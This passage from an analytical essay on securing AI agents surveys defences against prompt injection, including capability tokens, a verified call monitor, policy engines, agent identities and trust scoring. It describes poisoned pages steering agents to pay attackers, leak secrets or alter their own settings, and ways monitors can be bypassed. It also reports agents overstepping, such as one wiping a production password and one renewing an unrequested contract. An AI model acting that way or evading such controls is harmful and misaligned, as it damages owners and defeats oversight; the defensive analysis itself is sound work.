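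1. The model proposes a call to `send_money` with the attacker's account as the recipient and `pay_bill` as the declared purpose. A wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to a policy engine, and nothing has yet reached the bank.
2. The engine checks that the agent is not suspended and has a high enough trust score, that the policy lists the tool and allows the declared purpose, that the agent has already obtained permission for any prerequisite step, and that the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination.
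3. The engine also checks the source of the recipient. It has recorded which values came from where, and the attacker's account appears only in a field that the policy marks as untrusted.
4. The engine refuses, logs the reason, lowers the agent's trust score and returns the reason to the agent, which can continue with the bill.

If the owner had named the recipient in his request, the same call could have passed. The engine would then have issued a signed token valid for one payment within 30 seconds. The agent would have presented the token to a separate gateway, which checks its signature, expiry, remaining uses and holder, and confirms that the call matches it before forwarding the call. The declared purpose is weak evidence by itself because the model supplies it, and a model hijacked by prompt injection can write `pay_bill` as easily as any other.

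The token is a capability in Hardy's sense, and agents can pass it on only under a rule of attenuation, which allows a recipient the same authority or less. Suppose a supervisor's token permits action a on resource r for b calls until time e, and allows d further handovers. A worker's token, with values marked by a prime, is valid only if:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

A worker therefore can't turn permission to read an account into permission to pay from it, and the chain must end because d falls at every handover. The inequality for b limits each worker separately, so by itself it would let a supervisor with one remaining call give one call to each of three workers. A system must also count the workers' total use. *L3M* does this by lending budget to child agents, and it includes a proof that, for a single batch of loans, a family of agents cannot use more than its root was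 given.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks for prompt injection, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
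| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

GPT-5.4's zeros are presumably due to the model as well as the policies. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o changed arguments the policy didn't protect, some used fields that nobody had labelled untrusted, and others asked only for a misleading written answer, which a check on tools can't stop. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, so it had the same gaps. The GPT-4o results are a better guide to how well the policies work when a model is easier to mislead.

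The researchers ran each condition once. Both sides of each comparison faced the same attacks, so nobody adapted an attack to AgentCap's rules. The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then froze it before testing. The operator of a general assistant doesn't have a list of future tasks to work from.

AgentCap's trust score could also give an attacker a way to interrupt legitimate work. By default, the score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. If an operator used that policy with the default settings, a single refused call would reduce the score to 0.56 and block the owner's real payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back above 0.8.

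### A monitor that remembers earlier calls

Some calls are harmless the first time but harmful when repeated, so *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls. Gao also co-wrote the AgentCap paper, so the two designs are not independent. The core of Agenra is written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can prove statements about a program and have the computer check the proofs.

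In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. Before the agent starts, the application installs rules that the agent cannot change. The text must come from a function that removes the private fields, the address must come from a particular directory lookup, and the agent gets one attempt. If hostile text causes the model to try to send the full report, the monitor blocks the email because the report is still marked confidential. The monitor also blocks an email to any address that doesn't match the one from the directory. It blocks a second email because it deducts the attempt before running the mail tool and doesn't restore it, even if the first email failed to send.

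The paper also shows that the effect of changing a permission can be hard to foresee. Suppose an agent has two permissions, which the monitor tries in order. The first allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. If the first is widened to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then delete A again, which the old rules prevented, but can no longer delete B. Narrowing the first permission back to B makes it possible again to delete A and then B, so a narrower permission can allow a sequence of calls that a wider one blocked. This complicates any proposal to let a model change its own controls as long as it only tightens them.

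Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certified change can still be unsafe. The checker also certified raising the email limit from one to two because all existing workflows still worked, even though the agent could now send Alice a second email.

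The evidence from live agents is weaker. Fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the private report in 15 of 20 trials and an unguarded Hermes model do so in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it, but a simple handwritten guard did equally well. In trials on GitHub tasks with three configurations of Claude, the attacks failed even without a guard, so these trials could not show any security benefit.

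Agenra's proofs cover only its Lean core. Operators still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, and the declarations of what each tool does. Ordinary Python objects separate the agent from the monitor but do not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code in the same process might bypass the monitor.

These designs keep the policy out of the model's reach, but they barely address harm that carries over from one session to the next. *Bounded Agents* assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. Agenra's main guarantees assume a fresh task, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking values through persistent memory to future work. The results therefore support the weaker version of the position, but they do not test what happens when an agent loads a poisoned memory file in a later session.

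### "The model is never the control"

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, give companies much the same advice in a joint chapter of a 2026 e-book on cloud security. AWS's *Agentic security* introduces the chapter. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes its central rule: "The model is never the control."

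The chapter starts with the common mistake of telling an agent in its prompt to show each user only the records they may see. Since someone can talk the model out of this, the chapter recommends applying the user's permissions when the software retrieves records, so that forbidden ones never reach the model. It also recommends that a policy engine check every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows, and it calls this default refusal the most critical pattern for securing agents. High-impact actions go to a person, however confident the system is. Backups belong in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that the agent can still write to ordinary data but its bad writes do less damage.

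This is professional advice from an interested party. AWS sells tools for these tasks and, according to the SANS Institute, sponsored its own session at the event connected with the e-book. AWS's reasoning is consistent with the research but adds no independent test.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* is less categorical about the future. It summarises AWS's advice to the US standards agency NIST, calls for fixed controls outside the model, and says that operators should give agents more autonomy only as they earn it. An operator might begin by approving every action of a certain kind before it runs, then review such actions afterwards, and eventually stop reviewing them. This is compatible with the fourth step because the organisation grants the autonomy and can withdraw it. But AWS also expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed controls.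 Those agents would have to read something to make their decisions, so the first two premises would apply to them too.

### Who writes the policy

These designs only move trust from the model to whoever writes the policy, as their designers largely concede. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that their review tools "cannot compensate for" an over-permissive policy or a wrongly trusted source. Hempel and colleagues add that a user's intent can rarely be fully specified in advance. Agenra's first policy for the report task had no rule about where the email's text had to come from. When its developers replayed calls recorded in their live trials, the policy let through five that the handwritten guard refused, until they added the missing rule.

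The infrastructure can fail as well. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, of which more than 40 per cent offered tools without authentication.

Moving the trust still helps, mainly because a person writes the policy before the hostile page arrives. An attacker therefore has to find an existing mistake and can't use the page to cause a new one. People and programs can also search a written policy for mistakes and correct the faulty line, whereas a model that gives way to a particular phrasing has no such line to correct. AgentCap's analyser, for instance, found a rule for deleting customers that no agent could ever use, because its conditions contradicted each other.

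The benefit shrinks if a model writes the policy during the task. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, the model that performed the tasks also generated the rules for Progent, an earlier system. Progent allowed more attacks than AgentCap and completed fewer tasks, often because its rules blocked legitimate calls. AWS's tools also let a model draft a policy from a team's plain-language description, but people can then review the draft.

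The owner of a personal assistant usually writes its policy, and may have neither the time nor the training to do it well. An owner who leaves OpenClaw on Full Access has complied with the fourth step, because he, not the model, decided what the agent may do. But his policy still lets a poisoned page change most of his settings.

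## The case for letting an owner's agent use the owner's authority

An owner may have good reasons to leave OpenClaw on Full Access. He may think an agent working for one person should be able to do whatever that person could do on the same machine, including changing its own settings, without asking each time.

### One person and one machine

Most desktop software already runs with its user's authority. A text editor or a backup script can read or delete the files that the user's account can. Alpert (2025) notes in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that desktop operating systems have few strong boundaries between programs, and takes this as a reason to worry about people who let an agent run any command. A defender can reply that the agent gets only the access that users already give to most of what they install. The comparison holds for access but not for behaviour, because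 a text editor's code determines what it does with a file, whereas an agent's next command may depend on a web page that its owner has never seen.

Under OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, a gateway serves one trusted operator, who may run many agents. Anderson's panel worried in 1972 about users attacking one another, a problem that does not arise with only one user and that OpenClaw does not try to solve. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

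An agent can stop having a single operator without its owner noticing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that OpenClaw may take instructions from any participant once someone connects it to a shared Slack channel. The argument that relies on a single operator then no longer applies, even if the owner has not changed the agent's permissions.

Much of the product's value also comes from broad access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Letting the agent configure itself adds to that value. An owner who is out can ask over Telegram for something that needs a new plugin, and the agent can have the plugin installed without his opening a terminal. If every such change needed a person, an agent that found at three in the morning that it lacked a plugin would probably have to wait until its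 owner woke up.

### What OpenClaw permits by default

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and the agent runs shell commands on the host without asking. *Exec approvals* calls this "YOLO" mode, and OpenClaw's trust model describes the default as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

OpenClaw's approvals are meant mainly to guard against accidents. An approval covers one exact command and, where OpenClaw can identify it, the local file that the command runs. It doesn't cover every way an interpreter such as Python can load more code. For strong protection, OpenClaw recommends sandboxes and separate hosts. On this reasoning, a prompt before every command would keep interrupting the owner, who might soon approve without reading, and it still wouldn't contain a hostile model.

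Full Access extends this policy to settings by letting the agent make permitted changes through the delegation tool without approval. This is probably because a run with Full Access can usually execute commands as the owner anyway, including one that edits the configuration file. Requiring approval in the delegation tool would then delay an agent that used the tool without stopping one that edited the file from the shell. The tool also validates and records each change, so there is some sense in making it the easiest route.

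The way OpenClaw infers Full Access fits this explanation, because it ignores permissive settings for a command tool that the operator has disabled. An explicit choice of Full Access is harder to justify this way. OpenClaw acknowledges that this choice can let an agent run code even if it has no command tool, and the argument from existing access doesn't cover a new power.

OpenClaw also closes security reports that show only a successful prompt injection, because its policy is to assume that text can manipulate the model. A report must show the failure of a safeguard that should hold even when the model is manipulated, such as authentication, tool policy, the sandbox or an approval requirement. The flaw that let the model switch off command approvals met this test.

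Nous Research, which makes a rival agent called Hermes, has nearly the same rule. Its *Hermes Agent Security Policy* requires anyone reporting an injection to connect it to a further failure, such as a sandbox escape or a leak of credentials through a mechanism that should have stopped it.

The rule makes the status of an attack depend on the owner's settings. Suppose a poisoned page induces the agent to delete files in the owner's home directory. If he had turned on a sandbox that should have kept the agent out of that directory, the deletion reveals a vulnerability. If he had left the sandbox off, he loses the same files, but the maintainers can close the report because no security guarantee failed, so a closed report doesn't show that the attack was harmless. OpenClaw explicitly excludes reports based only on commands running on the host while the sandbox was off.

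OpenClaw also publishes a description of its security programme, which lists prompt injection as a documented risk and includes the promise that "Nothing is out of scope". This probably only appears to conflict with the policy, because the promise comes before a list of the product's components, while the policy covers which findings count as vulnerabilities in them. A researcher who had read only the description might still not expect their report to be closed.

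### An untrusted model with its owner's access

The *Security Policy* assumes a trusted operator but also says the model is not a trusted principal. These positions are compatible if they concern different decisions. Calling the model untrusted means other software shouldn't rely on its claims. The permissive settings reflect how much damage the operator is prepared to risk. He may knowingly accept the risk that the model will be misled, but the software may not let the model accept it for him.

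Some of OpenClaw's rules follow this principle closely, including the bar on an agent widening its own authority and a rule about consent. When an owner talks directly to the setup agent, he can approve a change in ordinary words, but the model conducting the conversation doesn't decide whether he has agreed. The host compares his reply with a fixed list of clear answers. If the reply isn't on the list, the host may make a separate call to a model that is given only his message and the proposed change. If the answer is still unclear, the change stays unapproved.

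It is less clear that owners accept the risk knowingly. In a statement of the project's direction, OpenClaw calls security "a deliberate tradeoff" and says that risky paths should be explicit and under the operator's control. It keeps setup in the terminal partly so that users see permissions and security settings from the start. But in *Why OpenClaw*, it tells people who run the agent for themselves that the defaults suit them and require no action. An older OpenClaw security guide advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience, which is the reverse of what the defaults do. An owner who has read these documents and kept the defaults has knowingly accepted the risk, but one who only installed the program may not know there was a decision to make.

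The principle also requires that the model be unable to bypass the operator's decision. In a default installation, an unsandboxed shell command may reach the configuration file that the approval rules protect. The two stances are therefore consistent as policy, but the policy needs an informed operator and a barrier the model can't bypass, and OpenClaw's defaults guarantee neither.

### Developers who turn the prompts off

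Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` that lets it act without asking first. In his blog post *Claude Code is my computer*, Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, recommends the option to anyone who is comfortable with "calculated risks" and has solid backups. He compares using it to talking to a competent colleague. Backups can restore a directory that the agent deletes by mistake, but they don't help if it sends a private key to someone else.

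Others object to the permission prompts themselves. Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) calls working with them too tedious and assumes that everyone turns them off. In *Agentic coding setup*, Domenic wants to run several tasks in parallel and step away from the computer. *Dangerously Skip Permissions* is a developer's account of how he kept asking why he was the limiting factor and gradually removed himself from the process.

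In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) says he prefers simple, predictable tools. His agent, Pi, has no routine approval prompts. According to a summary of his talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), he doesn't consider repeated confirmations of shell commands an adequate security model for everyone. Pi also shows the appeal of an agent that can change itself, because a user can develop an extension, reload it and try it without restarting the session.

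Skipping prompts and giving an agent its owner's full authority are separate choices. In *Permission modes*, Anthropic distinguishes whether Claude asks before acting from what its actions can reach. Several of these developers want no prompts but do want limits on reach:

- The developer at Illuminated Computing would not run Claude unrestricted in any mode, because the account holds cloud credentials, SSH keys and secrets belonging to dozens of customers.
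- Domenic concludes that running without prompts requires a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that he can delete afterwards.
- The author of *Dangerously Skip Permissions* gives Claude its own account on his computer, with its own SSH keys and no administrator rights.

Of these writers, Steinberger comes closest to arguing that an agent should have all of its owner's authority. The others mostly show that someone can reject approval prompts without wanting to give an agent that much authority. They are also enthusiasts writing about their own setups, so their posts explain why people want broad permissions but not how often those permissions lead to harm.

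Steve Yegge, a programmer who enjoys giving coding agents more and more freedom, does report harm. He gave one access to his live Google Cloud systems, and it promptly wiped a production database password and locked his network. His account, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", mentions no attacker. Yegge calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid", though he clearly finds the productivity tempting.

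### What the owner agreed to

An owner's consent to a task doesn't cover whatever a web page adds to it. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, gives a hypothetical case in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. An owner asks his agent to research a topic and prepare social media posts about it. One of the search results has instructions hidden in its HTML. The agent, again a confused deputy, follows them, reads the owner's secrets and publishes them in the posts. The owner had authorised it to read web pages and write posts, and the attacker needs little more than that.

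Willison got a lot of useful work done with permission checks off, but because of prompt injection, he warns readers never to do the same. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*, says no existing agentic system is secure against these attacks. If he is right, an owner can't avoid the risk by choosing a better product.

A defender can reply that an owner who turned on Full Access, knowing that pages can mislead the agent, accepted the risk that it might sometimes do things he would have refused. That is reasonable when the losses are his own, but much weaker when they fall on other people. The customers whose secrets are on the Illuminated Computing developer's machine would not have accepted that risk just because the developer chose those settings, and neither would the people whose private messages are in an owner's mailbox.

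### Isolating the whole machine

A defender can also reply that the operator should confine the agent to a machine where it can do little damage, then let it work freely there. The operator decides once which files and accounts to put on the machine and which networks the machine can reach. He doesn't need to predict every tool call, as the writer of an AgentCap policy must, and the agent can still install programs and repair its own settings. If the agent ruins the installation, the operator can delete the machine and start again.

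Nous Research gives a technical reason for preferring this approach. Hermes's approval gate looks for dangerous patterns in shell commands, but a shell is a full programming language, so no list of patterns can cover every harmful command. In *Secure Hermes on a work machine*, Nous Research describes its deny rules as protection against an "honest-but-wrong agent", not a hostile one. OpenClaw's tool restrictions have a related weakness because they filter tools by name. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* makes clear that forbidding the `write` tool doesn't make an agent read-only if it can still run shell commands.

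How much an isolated machine protects the operator depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. Hermes can run only its shell and file operations in a container, which leaves its code-execution tool, plugins and MCP servers outside. The operator can instead put the entire agent process in a sandbox, so that the same limits apply to every route. Nous Research recommends this second arrangement for agents that read the open web, incoming email or other material the operator doesn't control. Its supported security posture excludes running such an agent directly on the operator's ordinary account. So although Nous Research is sceptical about policing individual actions, it doesn't endorse OpenClaw's default arrangement.

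Isolation also doesn't protect against harmful work that leaves the machine. In *Living Dangerously with Claude*, a forum discussion opened by FromTheArchives, the commenter matthewdgreen considers an agent that writes thousands of lines of code after an injection has subverted it. The developer barely reviews the code, then publishes it or runs it somewhere with network access. The sandbox protected the developer's computer while the agent was writing, but the attacker's code can do damage once it leaves the sandbox.

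*Why OpenClaw*, which compares OpenClaw with Hermes, points out that if an agent, its chat connections, its credentials and its shell all run under one user account, putting them in a virtual machine protects the host but leaves them exposed to one another. OpenClaw has an interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. A poisoned page could still lead the isolated agent to connect itself to an attacker's MCP server and use any credentials within reach.

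A personal assistant needs some of its owner's credentials to be useful. An agent on a spare computer can still empty its owner's mailbox if he has signed it in to his email. For agents that a company's staff share, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts, and warns against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts there. An owner who followed that advice for his own assistant would limit what an attacker could reach through a poisoned web page, but the assistant would work from its own accounts and have only part of his authority.

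## The case for giving the agent its own limited identity

Giving an assistant its own accounts is a step towards a third position, which holds that an agent should be a separate principal. It acts for a person but logs in with credentials that belong only to the agent. Its operator gives it narrow authority, which ends with the task unless the operator withdraws it sooner. Supporters include OpenAI, the network company Cloudflare and NIST, which all write mainly for organisations with many employees and agents.

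### Borrowed logins and bare labels

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. A service then can't tell the person from the agent, so nobody can later establish which of them made a payment or opened a health record. An agent that runs under its user's account on a laptop causes the same problem. A shared login is also awkward to revoke, because changing the password locks out the owner along with the agent.

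Permanent API keys are little better, because they work for anyone who holds them and usually give access to a whole service. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers.

Supporters of separate identities agree that the model is untrusted, but that label isn't enough to set an agent's permissions or trace its actions. An agent that books travel and an agent that runs payroll are equally untrusted, yet they need different permissions. If one of them does damage, investigators can't work out which agent to stop or whom it was working for from a record that names only "an untrusted model". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, therefore builds an agent's identity from its software, the running process, the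 task and often the client program and session. It treats the agent as a "non-human principal", separate from the employee who started the task.

### One request and two sets of permissions

Suppose an accountant asks her company's bookkeeping agent to compare two ledgers and post the result to the finance team's channel. She and the agent have separate permissions, and the agent may do only what both sets allow:

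| Action | Accountant | Agent | Agent acting for the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the bank ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post to the finance channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll records | Yes | No | No |
| Read the legal team's contracts | No | Yes | No |

The agent can take only the actions in U ∩ A, where U is the set of actions the user is allowed to take and A is the set the agent's own identity allows. In the payroll row, this limits what a misled agent can do with the accountant's authority. In the contracts row, it stops the accountant from using the agent to read files that the company has closed to her. The employee who asked an agent for everyone's salary could get around restrictions in this way.

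The agent can still email suppliers, although the task doesn't require it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published in August 2026, removes such unneeded permissions with a task template, which lists what one kind of task needs. The agent starts with T ∩ U ∩ A, where T is the template, and the owners of the data can impose further limits. People write the template in advance, and the agent can't negotiate a wider one while it works.

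Hardy's compiler illustrates a drawback of the rule. The compiler in effect had the union of its own authority and its user's. Limiting it to the intersection would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its usage statistics, because users had no right to write to the directory that held them. An agent that needs to do something its user may not do, such as updating a shared index, needs a separate grant for it.

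In Silverlock's design, the components that enforce the rules also write the audit log, because hostile text can influence the model's own account of what it did. If the bookkeeping agent tried to read payroll, the log would record:

- the run and its task template
- the accountant as the person who started it, and the agent as the current actor
- the operation, the records requested and the component that made the decision
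- the refusal, and which permissions the run still had at that point

With a borrowed login, the read would have succeeded and the log would have shown the accountant reading payroll.

An agent that serves several people at once is much harder to handle. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't, and they share an agent in one channel. The agent leaks the figures if it answers Bob from a document that only Alice may read, but it becomes much less useful to Alice if it uses only what both may read. Silverlock doubts that a complete solution is possible today, and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which agents violated privacy in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases.

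### What the standards leave open

Companies can already build parts of this with OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another service without the user's password. OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020, works roughly as follows:

1. A program presents the token it has to a token service.
2. The service applies its own policy and returns a new token, which it can limit to a particular resource, recipient or kind of access.
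3. A field called `act` in the new token names the current actor, and can also list earlier actors in the chain.

The ledger system can then see that the bookkeeping agent is acting for the accountant. Another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for a more specific permission, such as one payment of a stated amount to a named supplier instead of general access to payments. According to NIST, its designers were responding to the fixed, coarse permissions in ordinary tokens.

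Neither standard specifies how much authority a task should have. In Token Exchange, the token service's policy determines how narrow the new token is, and a loose policy can pass on nearly all of the original token's authority. Rich Authorization Requests let a program describe a payment precisely, but a hijacked agent can use them just as precisely to describe a payment the attacker wants. Neither standard establishes whether a request began with the user or with a web page the agent had read.

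A related standard, DPoP, makes stolen tokens harder to use by tying each one to a secret key. Silverlock points out that the proof sent with each request covers the web address and the type of request but not its contents. The software that holds the key must therefore send exactly the request it checked, or someone could change the payee after the check.

NIST has started work on these gaps. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. They proposed a project on agents inside companies and left individuals' own agents for possible later work.

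The next major step was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the February paper drew more than 600 responses and that the ten tenets cover consumers as well as companies. The tenets include giving agents their own traceable identities, keeping their access minimal and revocable, and separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. To stop a confused deputy, they combine delegation and least privilege with deterministic access decisions, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

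Owners of personal assistants will probably wait longest for their agents to have their own identities. A company can issue identities to its own agents, but an individual depends on his bank or email provider to recognise his agent as separate from him. NIST says work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage, and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

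### Authority that only shrinks

A permission set fixed at the start of a task doesn't reflect what the agent reads afterwards. Silverlock addresses this with a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when the agent touches certain data. The main example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. Before the agent starts, the software gives it ten minutes of access to the processor's report, the two ledgers, a tool for opening support cases with the processor, and one fixed type of message to the finance channel.
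2. The agent requests the report. The policy marks it as protected, so the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, holds it back.
3. The run loses access to the processor and the support tool. Every component that enforces the limits must confirm the change, and if one doesn't, the report stays withheld.
4. The harness releases the report to the model, and the agent reads the ledgers.
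5. A note in one ledger contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. A direct network connection to the same destination also fails.

The ratchet's rule is Cₜ₊₁ ⊆ Cₜ, where Cₜ is the set of permissions after t steps. It narrows authority over time within one run, whereas AgentCap's attenuation narrows authority as one agent hands it to another. Nobody can restore a lost permission during the run, even by renewing the credential. Work that needs a lost permission requires a new task. If that task receives the protected data, it begins under the same restrictions unless an authorised step has lowered the data's classification.

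The ratchet closes the route to the support desk before the model sees the data, so it doesn't have to recognise the planted text and works whether or not the model obeys it. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still escape through an approved destination that has been compromised, an output format that is too loose, or any route the software doesn't control.

The mechanism is mainly meant to prevent data leaks, but an operator could presumably also use it to protect settings. If reading an outside web page removed the agent's right to change settings, the OpenClaw owner's poisoned page could not connect his agent to an attacker's MCP server, even in a run that had started with broad authority. The rule would also block some honest requests. An owner who asked his agent to read a plugin's installation page and then install the plugin would have to start a second task.

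Cloudflare's design also uses past behaviour to adjust future permissions. A review system searches the logs for permissions that successful runs never use and for refusals that recur in failed runs, then proposes changes to the template. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, so a person must approve each proposal, and approved changes affect only later tasks.

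Silverlock presents an architecture but reports no tests of it. The architecture's usefulness depends on how well organisations can classify their data and how many legitimate tasks the ratchet would interrupt. Cloudflare sells the kind of network platform a company could build it on.

### A model that judges each request

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's approach, which checks each action on each piece of data. Fixed policies set a minimum level of protection. Beyond that, an AI "reasoning engine" considers the user's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's logs. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. Slower analysis continues in the background and can cut off some or all of a user's access.

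In one example, an employee prompts an agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports, and the agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. Google's older system allows the access because the employee and the agent both have valid identities. The new system finds that the employee handles financial-services accounts in one region and has no assignment that requires the document. It asks her to confirm that she intended the request and to get approval from the team that owns the data.

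The example doesn't show that the engine is necessary. If SalesGenie's permissions named individual documents, intersecting them with the employee's permissions would have blocked the strategy paper without any reasoning about the employee. The engine would matter more if she and the agent were both allowed to read a report but she had no apparent reason to want it, because a list of permissions doesn't distinguish that request from a legitimate one.

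One objection is that Google now trusts one model to judge another, and that the engine can read the agent's prompts and plans, which may contain the attacker's text.

Google's design limits this danger because the engine can't override the fixed policies, and much of its evidence comes from sources that a web page can't easily alter, such as personnel records. If the engine can only add restrictions, the company keeps the protection of the fixed policies even when the engine is misled, so the objection is weak in that case.

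It is stronger against some of the other uses Valente and Zalewski propose. They imagine the engine eventually dropping security-key checks that it classifies as unnecessary, so a mistake would remove a protection. They also use AI to label the sensitivity of documents before anyone requests them, and fixed policies then rely on those labels. If a model labels a secret document as ordinary, even a perfectly enforced rule will release it. Mellafe Zuvic's requirement for policies would rule this out.

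OpenAI limits a reviewing model's role according to the consequences of an action. The model may point out ambiguities and recommend that a person look at them, but it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. Beyond Zero can meet that standard if its fixed policies cover every such action.

The paper reports no measurements. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says early internal deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but this is the company's account of its own system. Silverlock considers the two approaches compatible, since an engine has fewer ways to be wrong if the agent it judges has fewer permissions.

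### Authority that follows measured trust

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting an agent's authority according to a calculated level of trust. In their motivating example, an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links. The same permission covers both uses, so they want access decisions to depend on what the agent has read and what it is about to do.

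One method divides trust by risk to get a ratio, S = T / R. Trust is the product of five scores: the reliability of the information's source, the model's confidence, the consistency of its conclusions, the reliability of the tool and the safety of what the tool returns. Risk is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the effects could spread. If the ratio is high, the agent proceeds. If it is middling, a person decides, and if it is low, the action is blocked.

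In one of their examples, an advertisement on a web page contains hidden text ordering a bank transfer. They score the source at 0.1 and the model's reading of the text at 0.9, and multiply the two to get 0.09. They score the intended action at 0.3 because the user was only browsing, and the risk of a transfer at 1.0. The ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5.

The researchers chose these scores themselves, so the example illustrates the formula without testing it. It also reveals a problem with the threshold. If no trust score can exceed 1, as in all their examples, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach 1.5. Even a transfer the user had personally requested would fail. That may be sensible for bank transfers, but then the measured trust has no effect on whether the agent may proceed alone.

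Unlike OpenClaw's owner check, the formula could in principle treat a settings change differently when the idea came from a web page. The survey assigns higher risk to changes in system configuration, and a web page would have a low source score. Because the scores are multiplied, an attacker couldn't compensate for a source score of 0.1 by making the model very confident. He would do better to get his text into a source the system rates highly, such as an internal document.

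To use the formula, however, software must trace each request to the source that led to it. Shi and colleagues list this as an open research problem and also want confidence measures that attackers can't fake.

One argument for abandoning fixed permissions is a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. But a monitor can refuse a forbidden deletion when the agent attempts it, without having predicted the attempt, so the proof gives no reason to abandon fixed permissions. The email example is a better argument, because even a perfectly enforced permission would still allow the harmful use.

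### A hijacked agent within its permitted scope

Task-based limits narrow that remaining space. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the amount is within its limit, but renewal means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Permission only to process approved invoices would block the renewal, which a general permission to make payments would allow. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token that records its purpose, and exchanging that token for short-lived credentials that each cover a particular resource and action.

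An attacker can still misuse the permissions an agent has left, however narrow its task. A planted note might cause the bookkeeping agent to report that two ledgers match when they don't. The agent would read only files it may read and post only where it may post, so the intersection and the ratchet would both allow the false report. The log would correctly record that the agent acted for the accountant, but not whether she would have wanted that report.

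A separate identity helps mainly after the agent has posted the report. Investigators can see which agent posted it and that the agent had opened the ledger containing the note. They can also shut down that agent without locking the accountant out of her own accounts. OpenAI warns that the shutdown takes care, because a token that another service already holds may keep working after the agent stops, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

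Temporary authority can also have lasting effects. If the bookkeeping agent is allowed to create scheduled jobs, a job remains after the credential used to create it expires, and may run with new credentials each time. OpenAI advises operators to review lasting effects when a task ends. An operator who doesn't want to rely on that review can leave schedules, settings and credentials out of the agent's permissions. That operator would then treat control state the same way as people who think the model should have no authority over it.

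## Whether models are reliable enough to hold authority

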